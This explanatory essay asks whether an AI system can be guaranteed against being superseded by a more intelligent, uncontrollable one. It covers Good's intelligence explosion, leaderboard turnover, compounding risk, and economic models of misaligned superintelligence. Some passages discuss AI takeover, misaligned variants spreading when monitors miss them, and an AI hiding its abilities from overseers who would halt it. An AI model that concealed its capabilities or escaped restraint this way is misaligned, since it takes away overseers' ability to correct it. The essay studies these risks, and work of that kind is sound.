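# Can Any AI System Be Guaranteed Against Being Superseded by a More Intelligent One?

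## What does it mean for an AI system to be superseded, and what would count as a guarantee?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is superseded when another system surpasses its intelligence across most of the tasks that matter, whether or not the older system is kept running. This is routine in the industry and, for most purposes, welcome. But it can be a safety problem because an AI system that behaves well may offer people little protection if somebody later builds a more intelligent one that behaves badly.

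An AI model is the trained core of such a system. Its developer adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the program does well on examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. The best-known models today are language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini, which take in text and produce text, computer code or instructions to other software. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given date. A model is aligned if it reliably pursues the aims its developers or users intend. Alignment is separate from capability, so a model can be very effective at pursuing the wrong aim. A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

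### Good's argument

The idea that machines might design machines more intelligent than themselves is much older than these models. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper opens by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", so he did not mean the idea mainly as a warning.

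Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which capability grows rapidly because AI systems build better AI systems, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

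The central step, that a machine better than every human engineer at design could improve on itself, is stronger than it may first seem. If people built the machine, then the best design people can manage is at least as good as it is. A machine that surpasses them at design can produce something better than their best, and so better than itself. This assumes that better designs exist, and whether intelligence has a ceiling is a separate question. The argument also doesn't establish how fast improvement would be. Growth would be explosive only if later improvements did not come much more slowly than earlier ones or turn out much smaller.

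Good believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how assemblies of nerve cells hold memory and meaning. Developers built today's models mainly by training them on large amounts of data, but the argument does not depend on how the first ultraintelligent machine is built.

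Good's proviso about docility poses a harder problem. Docility in his sense is close to what researchers now call corrigibility, which means accepting correction, modification or shutdown by human overseers. Good attached this condition to the first ultraintelligent machine, but his reasoning implies that the first machine may not stay the most intelligent for long. A machine's skill at design does not by itself make its successor docile. A docile machine might well build a docile successor if it knew how and people asked for one, but nothing in the 1965 argument ensures this.

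### Three routes to being superseded

A successor is a later, more capable system. The existing system may improve itself or build its own replacement, which is the case Good had in mind. The successor may also come from the existing system's developer or from a rival company or state.

The process in which AI systems build their own successors is usually called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic describes its full form as "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", in a research note quoted by the newsletter article *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?*. Anthropic sees its own data as heading towards this point. According to the article, its engineers now ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The article also describes how Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, gave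 a small model of his to an AI agent, which cut the model's training time by 18 percent without his help, though Karpathy had chosen the project. Much current AI development lies between a company building its next model and a model building its own successor, and AI's share of the work can grow without anyone noticing when one becomes the other.

The other two routes require no such speculation, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was superseded through both in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, against 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's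 own figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

A promise that closes one of these routes leaves the others open because it binds only the party that makes it. If OpenAI trained a model to refuse, with complete reliability, to help design a successor, engineers could still train the next model with other tools. If OpenAI instead decided never to build anything more capable than its current model, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could still do so. Such a decision, by a developer or a state, is called restraint. An agreement that covered every company would close more routes, but if it restricted only the training of new models, it would not stop a system that could already improve itself while running.

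A developer can also build a model without releasing it. Anthropic considered its Mythos system too powerful a hacking tool for the public and instead released Claude Fable 5, a constrained version. A developer can therefore have a dangerous model and still keep a pledge not to release one. The most intelligent system at a given time may be one that only its developer can use, in which case the released models have been superseded without their users knowing it.

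### How often the leading model changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, records ordinary supersession in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from over 50 benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores) into one number per model. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test because it is meant to measure a broad ability that is useful across many tasks.

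For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates a model's general capability to its expected score. In symbols, a model with capability *C* should score about

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *d*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *d*, where *a* is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score a half. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the pattern of results, so nobody has to decide by hand which tests are hard. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI has set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models carry information. The scale has no maximum.

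In a 2026 data insight on GPT-4's lead, Epoch AI counted how long each record-setting model kept the lead. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it, through June 2026, 17 further models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The table shows the six longest leads from that count, with scores from a newer edition of the index, from early September 2026, which lists each record-setting model.

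| Model | Developer | Took the lead | Days in the lead | ECI score | Overtaken by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 | 126.2 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 | 130.0 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 | 136.6 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
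| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 | 147.5 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 | 150.0 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |

The count of 17 is less certain than it looks, because Epoch AI treats any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead by scoring about 0.3 points higher, but the uncertainty interval around GPT-4's score is more than nine points wide. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds benchmarks and recalculates. In the data behind the count of 17, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, but by September Fable 5 was ahead by 162.5 to 161.7. The September table also shows 17 changes of leader after GPT-4, though not exactly the same ones. Epoch AI estimates that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

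The September table shows that a company could not have guaranteed its best model's lead by promising not to surpass it. In eight of the 17 changes of lead, OpenAI overtook its own model. In the other nine, the lead passed from one company to another, and OpenAI lost it in five of those, three times to Anthropic and twice to Google DeepMind. If OpenAI had made such a promise in early 2024, the promise would not have stopped Anthropic from taking the lead with Claude 3 Opus.

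Models have continued to overtake one another since. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 on the index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 still led by 167 to 164. Whether a model is "more intelligent across most of the tasks that matter" thus depends partly on judgement, since two models can each lead on different tasks and people may disagree about which tasks matter. By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. Fable 5.2 also took first place on a separate ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

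### Being overtaken by a system that nobody can restrain

When Claude 3 Opus slightly outperformed GPT-4, Anthropic could still retrain Claude, limit its use or withdraw it. People who study AI safety worry about a more intelligent system that neither humans nor older AI systems could correct, shut down or stop from achieving its goals. If that system were also misaligned, people would have no remedy.

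First place on the ECI is poor evidence that a model has reached this point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two leading models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the organisation's standard for an employee, which is far lower than the standard in Good's definition. A low score is not always reassuring either. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own domain, and a model that specialised in breaking into computers might be hard to contain. Models without enough published results get no score, and the table behind the 2026 data insight lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview without one.

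The two kinds of overtaking are still related. From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose by 36 points in 39 months, through 17 steps that averaged about two points each. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. If that rate held over the whole period, which is a large assumption, 36 points would be about seven doublings, or more than a hundredfold increase, even though no single step looks like a break. A system beyond restraint could arrive as one more change of leader, a few weeks after the last, and no score on the index marks the point at which a model becomes impossible to control.

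A guarantee against every kind of supersession would have failed 17 times in little more than two years. It would be more useful to guarantee that an event *E* never happens, where *E* is a person or an AI system bringing about a more intelligent system that is unaligned and that people cannot restrain. Preventing all supersession would prevent *E*, but so would ensuring that each later system was aligned or that people could always restrain it.

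### How strong a guarantee could be

The word "guarantee" covers assurances of very different strength, and much confusion comes from mistaking a weak one for a strong one.

A logical proof is the strongest kind of guarantee. It would show that *E* cannot happen, given certain premises, and it would hold for every machine that the premises describe, including machines that nobody has thought of yet. Its conclusion could be false only if a premise were false. The premises have to state correctly what "aligned" means and how the physical computer behaves, and they have to cover everyone who might build a machine. For example, a valid proof about the code of one company's successor model would not cover a model that another company writes.

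Short of proof, someone might offer an upper limit, such as one in a thousand, on the total probability of *E* over all routes and all future time. A limit of one in a thousand for each new model is a much weaker promise, because the risk accumulates over generations. Even with a limit on total probability, calculation cannot settle what chance of permanently losing control people ought to accept.

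Some promises hold for a fixed period. A pledge that *E* will almost certainly not happen in the next ten years doesn't cover the eleventh, but ten years might be long enough to find something better. Such a pledge would also be far more ambitious than it sounds. If the leading model kept changing every seven weeks, it would change more than seventy times in ten years.

The remaining kind depends on an institution, such as a treaty organisation, a regulator or the management of a company. The promise is that *E* will not happen as long as the institution survives and does its job. Part of that job is verification, which means checking that each party is keeping the agreement and has no hidden projects. If *I* stands for the institution holding, then

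P(*E*) ≤ P(*E* given *I*) × P(*I*) + P(not *I*).

The last term tends to dominate. If an agreement keeps the chance of *E* over a century to 1 percent while it is in force, but has a 20 percent chance of collapsing during that century, the lowest overall limit it can guarantee is just under 21 percent. Stricter rules would barely lower that limit, so it would help more to make the agreement harder to abandon.

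Actual promises often combine these kinds implicitly. A proof about a successor's code may assume that the developer will run only that code, in which case the guarantee also depends on an institution. A company's pledge to hold back any model that fails its safety tests covers only that company's models, and only for as long as its management chooses to keep the pledge.

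## Why would the safety of one AI system depend on what is built after it?

The concern that a well-behaved AI system may not protect people from a later one rests on an argument with three premises:

1. People deploy a safe AI system, *A*.
2. Somebody later builds a more intelligent system, *B*, which can undo whatever *A* secures.
3. Nothing about *A* ensures that *B* is safe.

Therefore, the safety of *A* does not settle whether people remain safe.

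This argument shows only that knowing *A* is safe is not enough to know how things will end. *B* may still turn out well, and the argument gives no probability that it won't. *A* could remove the uncertainty by stopping people from building *B*, restraining *B* once it exists, or making sure that *B* is safe too, but each of these requires *A* to do more than behave well.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) drew the distinction behind this argument in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. A local solution is a way to align or contain a particular AI system, while a global solution ensures that no AI system on Earth is dangerous. Most of the proposals they knew of were local.

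In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds the same limit into his definition of success. He counts the problem as solved once somebody can safely use the main abilities of superintelligent AI agents and AI systems have not yet seized control from people. Meeting this definition does not guarantee safety for the next few decades, let alone permanently. A developer could meet it when a dangerous AI system was already loose, or when less cautious developers held far more power.

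Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that nobody can in general certify that a complex AI system will stay aligned in all the conditions in which people might use it. He adds that several AI systems can behave badly as a group even if each is aligned. If so, a new system could cause trouble without being misaligned itself. The three-premise argument does not depend on these claims, since its conclusion follows even if *A* is safe.

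### Would a safe system make the next one safe?

If *A* is safe, it might well help make *B* safe. Carlsmith's main reason for wanting a safe superintelligence is that people could ask it to design the next generation safely, or to tell them that it can't. It could also help them deal with less cautious developers. If such a system tried its hardest and found no safe way to go further, he argues, people would have done no better on their own.

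But this help does not guarantee that later systems will be safe. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), describes how the plan could fail. People might make some fairly capable systems safe, ask them what to do next, and get no good answer. They might then build more capable systems to ask, and again get no good answer. This could continue until people build systems that they don't know how to make safe.

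The report also explains why the methods that made *A* safe may not work for *B*. One way to make a system safe is to limit what it can do. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, could still help to cure cancer and would be much less dangerous than one good at everything. People can predict and correct a weaker system more easily, and it would struggle to seize power, which gives it more reason to cooperate. However, developers have strong incentives to keep making the most capable systems more capable. As they do, the systems that matter most stop resembling *A*, and a method that works only on limited systems becomes obsolete, even though *A* itself may be as safe as ever.

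Controls on a system's surroundings can become obsolete too. Carlsmith compares them to an employer's precautions with a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer pays Bob for his work and keeps him away from the company's bank account. These precautions are enough for an ordinary contractor, but if Bob were a much better hacker, they might fail without the employer noticing. Anyone who relies on such controls has to strengthen them each time the systems improve. *B* may also come from a rival that does not know *A*'s methods or does not want to pay for them.

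If *B* is aligned, people may welcome its power to overrule *A*. A more accurate medical system, for instance, ought to be able to correct a less accurate one. But it matters whom *B* is aligned with. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every domain, would work towards bad outcomes if the people it served had thoughtless or malicious goals. *B* could be perfectly aligned with its developer and still undo what *A* had secured for everybody else.

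### Does greater intelligence bring the power to override?

The second premise needs much more than a small lead, as the changes of leader on Epoch AI's index show. A large enough gap could still build up in small steps if *A* stays the same while developers keep improving on each other's models.

Many researchers believe that a large enough gap in intelligence would be decisive. *Misalignment or misuse?* finds it plausible that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate humanity if it wanted to. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk down into chains of reasoning, reconstructs the usual argument that people could neither control nor negotiate with a vastly more intelligent being, because it could predict and exploit them. These arguments don't establish how large the gap would have to be.

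An older system may also have advantages other than intelligence. It may already run the power stations and data centres when its rival has only a few computers, and a large number of weaker systems might outdo a single stronger one. But the advantage of numbers has a limit. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's *How might we solve the alignment problem* noted that although a team of four-year-olds can beat one five-year-old, enough five-year-olds could beat any number of four-year-olds. An AI system is software, so anyone with enough computers can copy it. The older system's lead in numbers would therefore last only as long as its operators could keep computers away from the newer one.

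*AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, argues that AI will usually favour attackers over defenders, because protection has to be precise and each further gain in precision is harder to achieve than the last, while somebody with enough power can do a great deal of damage at random. Encryption is an exception. A computer can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second, but breaking good encryption would, as far as anyone knows, take an impractical amount of computation however intelligent the attacker was. Even so, an attacker can get around the encryption by deceiving someone who has the key, and a defender has to guard against every trick of this kind.

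A more powerful system might be able to override people but have no good reason to do so. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine the ways humanity might survive extremely powerful AI and raise doubts about them. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that they have not shown that such systems would enter destructive conflict with humanity. States often have conflicting goals but do not inevitably destroy each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) reply that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only between roughly comparable powers. People may be unable to deter an AI system vastly more powerful than they are.

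Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even this need not lead to catastrophe. He assumes that a superintelligence is misaligned, wants resources and is too strong for people to punish. In one version of his model, it has rivals that are equally strong. If it takes everything that people have produced, it gains *S* at once. But people then move some of their production to a rival's territory, so it gains only a smaller amount, *s*, in each later period. If it takes a moderate amount, *T*, in every period, people stay. Moderation pays if

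δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where δ is the weight that the superintelligence gives to the next period compared with this one. For example, if *S* is 10, *s* is 2 and *T* is 5, then δ must be at least 0.625.

The same inequality applies if there are no rivals, because people who lose everything have less reason to keep producing. If the superintelligence has only one opportunity to take what it wants, people can produce just enough to live on until it pays them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the superintelligence nor flee from it, and it cares little about the future.

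However, avoiding the worst outcome is a low standard. Thompson accepts that his model also covers enslavement, with the superintelligence as a "rational slave-owner". Its restraint also depends on people continuing to produce something it wants and could not get more easily without them.

### When AI no longer needs people

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) studies what happens when that condition fails. In biology, mutualism is a relationship between two species that benefits both. Mohseni asks whether people and AI could remain partners because each needs the other, even if the AI does not care about people.

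His model divides one unit of resources between people, who receive a share *x*, and the AI, which receives the rest. In his calculations, people's welfare is

1 − e^(−*sx*),

where *s* now stands for how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1. AI raises *s*, so people can be as well off as before with a share of only 1/*s*. If AI made resources four times as productive, people would need a quarter of them.

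The AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own output and people's welfare:

(1 − α) × output + α × welfare.

The weight α measures how aligned the AI is. If α is 0, the AI gives people resources only in exchange for what they supply. The AI's output depends on its capability, κ, and on its share of the resources. Without human labour, institutions and infrastructure, it can produce a fraction, θ, of what it could with them, so an AI with a θ of 1 does not need people.

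If people and the AI fail to agree, people may end up worse off than they were before AI, because the AI can fight them for land, energy and materials or outbid them. An agreement only has to leave people better off than they would be without one, so they could accept a peaceful bargain and still be worse off than if AI had never existed.

Mohseni proves that when α is 0, both sides can benefit only if 1 − θ, the fraction of output that the AI would lose without people, is greater than both the share that people need and the share that keeps their labour and institutions going. In the example above, the AI would have to depend on people for more than a quarter of its output. The condition concerns how much the AI depends on people and does not include its capability. Mohseni compares this to the history of horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared once tractors and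 motor vehicles could do their work. Competition between AI systems for human partners would raise people's share, but never above 1 − θ, so the kind of rivalry Thompson describes stops helping people once AI can do without them.

People would also have leverage if they could damage the AI's operations. An AI that needed nothing from people could accept a deal that left them better off than before only if it would lose a larger fraction of its potential output in a breakdown than the share people need. But if the damage people can do stays the same while the AI's output grows, that fraction shrinks towards zero.

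Once both kinds of leverage are gone, only alignment can keep people as well off as before. If the AI also has nearly all the bargaining power, then α must exceed

κ / (κ + *m*),

where *m* is the rate at which people's welfare rises with extra resources when they have just the share they need. If *s* is 4, *m* is about 1.5, so α must be above 0.87 when κ is 10 and above about 0.99 when κ is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the consequence for successors does not. An α of 0.9 would be enough for the less capable system and too little for the more capable one. A developer could copy *A*'s degree of alignment perfectly into *B* and still leave people worse off than they were before AI.

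### Which AI systems spread

Mohseni then lets AI systems differ from one another. Suppose that each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves people a share *x*, while a misaligned one leaves them nothing and so grows faster unless somebody stops it. If monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and then remove a fraction σ of its resources, misaligned variants spread whenever

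σ*q* < *x*.

For example, if aligned variants leave people 20 percent of the resources and monitors take half of what a misaligned variant holds, the monitors must catch at least 40 percent of misaligned variants.

The danger is greater if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, because misaligned monitors do not report misaligned variants. If monitors would catch 80 percent of misaligned variants when all the monitors were aligned, then in this example misaligned variants die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues, without a model, that systems that do not prioritise gaining power are likely to lose influence to systems that do.

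Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a simple model in which a few aligned systems could protect everybody, though they do not rely on it. In the model, each superintelligence has a probability *p* of being aligned. If there is only one, people survive with probability *p*. If there are many, about a fraction *p* of them will be aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, people get about that fraction of all resources. If *p* is 30 percent, a cautious person would prefer the second case, because a guaranteed 30 percent of the resources is safer than a 30 percent chance of having everything. They note, however, that the systems might fight instead of bargaining, that misaligned ones might destroy humanity even with aligned ones present, and that making a system aligned might also make it less capable.

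Mohseni adds another reason to doubt that one well-aligned AI is enough. If several AI systems care about people, each benefits when another provides for them. In equilibrium, an AI gives people resources only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. The AIs that care most therefore give first and grow more slowly, while resources shift to those that care less. If any AI with resources is less aligned than a single AI would need to be, people's share eventually falls to the level that only restores their old welfare, or below it.

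These results depend on assumptions that Mohseni states but does not prove. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it depends less on people, has less to fear from them, bargains harder and can hurt them more. But new tasks for people might keep appearing, and then the AI would continue to depend on them. The claim that alignment must approach perfection also requires the AI's use for extra resources to keep outgrowing the benefit people get from those resources. If *s* rose as fast as κ, the required α would level off instead of approaching 1. An AI that wanted nothing people had could also leave them alone.

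Mohseni counts it as a sanction when a developer retires a misaligned model or customers abandon it. On that reading, the result describes the present situation fairly well, even though its assumption about selection may seem the least realistic. Companies decide which models to run today, and models do not keep resources or copy themselves in proportion to their wealth, but aligned models still last as long as people notice misaligned ones and are willing to stop using them.

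Law might protect the weaker party. Mohseni discusses the economist Robin Hanson, who hopes that people could live on income from their property under laws that all sides accept. He also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein to let AI systems own property and make contracts. Mohseni replies that such laws need an enforcer. If people can no longer enforce them, another AI must, and the problem becomes whether that AI is aligned. Binding commitments are therefore most likely to work if people obtain them while they still have leverage. People may not know when they are losing it, because even an aligned AI might have reason to hide its abilities if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable.

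### Could safety work make the first failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further and argue that making *A* safe could do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

They apply the same reasoning to AI. Suppose a safety failure, meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. Safety work delays the first failure, so AI is expected to be more powerful when it happens. If people should not do things they expect to make matters worse, they should not do safety work. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle, since the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion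 does not.

An optimist would deny that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. The counterargument is that safety depends on people and devices whose reliability has a limit. AI could help improve safety, but it would also increase the capacity for harm. Even if the two stayed in balance on average, the capacity for harm would sometimes exceed safety by chance, and the later this happened, the worse it would be.

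People could also try to limit the damage from failures rather than prevent them. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne think that this runs into the same limits, and that repairing damage is often harder than preventing it, just as anyone can make ripples in a pond with a stone but cancelling them takes extraordinary precision. They concede that some measures would do both, in the way that handles fixed to a rock face would let a climber go higher and also give her something to grab if she fell.

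Another group of replies concerns what happens after the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village, a town and a city, and people can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but it is obviously the right thing to do. The three philosophers agree that cases like this are complicated, but they doubt that AI disasters would be as independent of one another as these attacks, because a small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one.

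The argument applies only to safety measures that lead people to build more powerful systems. It does not apply if the climber comes down, or if developers make *A* safe and then stop. The philosophers mention bans on some AI research as a possible consequence. Their claim that failure is certain is much stronger than their claim that safety measures are imperfect, because imperfect measures make failure certain only if people keep taking risks that do not shrink fast enough.

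### How risk adds up over generations

Suppose that each new generation of AI systems has an independent 1 percent chance of including an unsafe successor. The chance that at least one of the first 50 generations includes one is then 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5 percent. If each generation lasted about seven weeks, the median lead on Epoch AI's index, 50 generations would take less than seven years.

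If the risk instead starts at 1 percent and halves with each generation, the total cannot exceed 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 percent, however many generations follow. The table shows the chance of at least one unsafe successor under several patterns of risk that all start at 1 percent.

| Risk in each generation | Over 50 generations | Over endless generations |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 39.5% | 100% |
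| Falls by a hundredth each time | 32.7% | 63.3% |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Halves each time | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% divided by the number of the generation | 4.4% | 100% |

The last row shows that the risk can approach zero and still fall too slowly for a lasting guarantee. The total stays below 100 percent over endless generations only if the individual risks add up to a finite number, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does not. The risk does not have to be zero, however. In practice, even this pattern would be quite safe, since the total would take roughly 10^30 generations to reach 50 percent. People could also limit the total by limiting the number of generations. For example, ten generations at 1 percent each give a total of 9.6 percent.

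The figure of 39.5 percent assumes that the generations' risks are independent. The total could be as low as 1 percent if the presence of one hidden flaw determined whether all generations were unsafe or none were, and it would be 50 percent if no two generations could both be unsafe. The 2 percent limit for a risk that halves holds in either case, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. Not every unsafe successor would escape human control, so these totals are upper limits on the chance of losing control in this way.

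Competition raises the overall risk, because each developer's risk of building an unsafe successor has to fall. If five developers each had an independent 1 percent chance of building one in every generation, the chance of at least one unsafe successor in 50 generations would be about 92 percent.

It is an open question whether the risk would fall with each generation. If Carlsmith is right that a safe system can help people build the next one, each success might reduce the risk further. If Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne are right that human fallibility puts a limit on reliability, the risk will eventually stop falling and the total will keep climbing. Even a risk of 0.1 percent per generation would add up to 63 percent over 1,000 generations. It would also be hard to know whether the risk was falling fast enough. If it halved each time, it would be about 1 in 50,000 by the tenth generation,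 which is too small to confirm from the record of earlier generations. The evidence would have to come from understanding why each new system was safe.

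## Is there a level of intelligence that no later machine could exceed?

No machine could supersede a system that had already reached the highest possible level of intelligence. Good's argument assumes that better designs always exist, but in a simple enough world they would not. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe games. A player with an optimal strategy never loses, and no machine can play better. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but this takes so much computation that real machines can only approach it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

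### The most intelligent agent that mathematics can define

To ask the same question about the real world, we need a definition of intelligence that covers more than games. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment responds with new observations and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a reward when it is right. Always guessing one is best if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent would notice if they were not and change its guess.

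The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others.

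The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. At each step, it considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* in general. Finding the shortest program that produces a given result requires knowing whether any shorter program will eventually produce it, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that even a program that could revise its answer forever would not always settle on AIXI's choice, though it could settle on one within any chosen margin of the best.

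Hutter concludes that machines can get ever closer to AIXI's score but never reach it. On this measure, every machine has a possible successor with a higher score if computing power is unlimited. But AIXI's score limits the gains. If a machine had 99 percent of that score, no successor could beat it by much more than 1 percent.

Which agent scores highest also depends on the programming language used to measure program length, because a different language changes the weights. Nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to choose the language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI scores close to the minimum under some choices, and that any computable agent can score close to the maximum under a suitable one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects the preference for simple environments that the weights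 are based on.

Even with a sensible language, the agent that scores highest on this scale need not perform best on Earth. AIXI starts with no knowledge of our world, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car it was driving. A specialised driving system would do better on the road, though worse in environments unrelated to driving.

### Every predictor fails at something

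To get rewards, an agent has to predict what its actions will lead to. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg asks whether a computer program could be unbeatable at prediction. The program reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each next digit, and it has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proves that no program can learn every sequence that a computer can generate.

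For any predictor *p*, we can build a sequence of bits that *p* always guesses wrong by making each bit the opposite of what *p* guesses after seeing the previous bits. For example, if *p* guesses 0 at the start and afterwards always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

| Bits so far | Guess by *p* | Actual next bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
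| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 1010…, and the predictor *p* gets every bit wrong. But a computer can generate this sequence by running *p*, so another predictor, *q*, can get every bit right by running *p* and guessing the opposite. Guessing randomly would not help *p*, because the sequence could always continue with whichever bit *p* was less likely to guess, and *p* would then do no better than a coin toss. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), this type of argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's theory of inductive reasoning.

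Failing on one sequence does not make *p* less intelligent than *q* overall. In the example, *p* correctly predicts every bit of 0000… and *q* predicts none of them. A predictor could fail on a contrived sequence and still be better than other predictors at everything people care about.

However, a third predictor can learn everything *p* can learn and also the sequence that defeats *p*. It runs both *p* and *q* and follows whichever has made fewer mistakes so far, a rule that Legg uses in one of his proofs. If either eventually stops making mistakes, the combined predictor does too. The same construction then produces a sequence that defeats the combined predictor, and a fourth predictor that can learn that sequence as well as everything the combined predictor can. Therefore, no computable predictor is the best in this sense, although each new one needs more computation and may make more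 mistakes early on.

The sequences that defeat a powerful predictor also take a lot of computation to produce, because one must run the predictor to learn its guesses. Legg shows that one short program can learn any sequence whose *n*th bit, for all large enough *n*, takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute. That probably includes any sequence that the physical world could keep producing. For a real AI system, the diagonal argument matters most if a rival has a copy of the system, since the rival could run the copy and then do the opposite of what the system predicts.

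### Can a machine create a more intelligent one by itself?

Even if intelligence has no general ceiling, each machine might be unable to make anything more intelligent than itself. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) proves a result like this for idealised machines.

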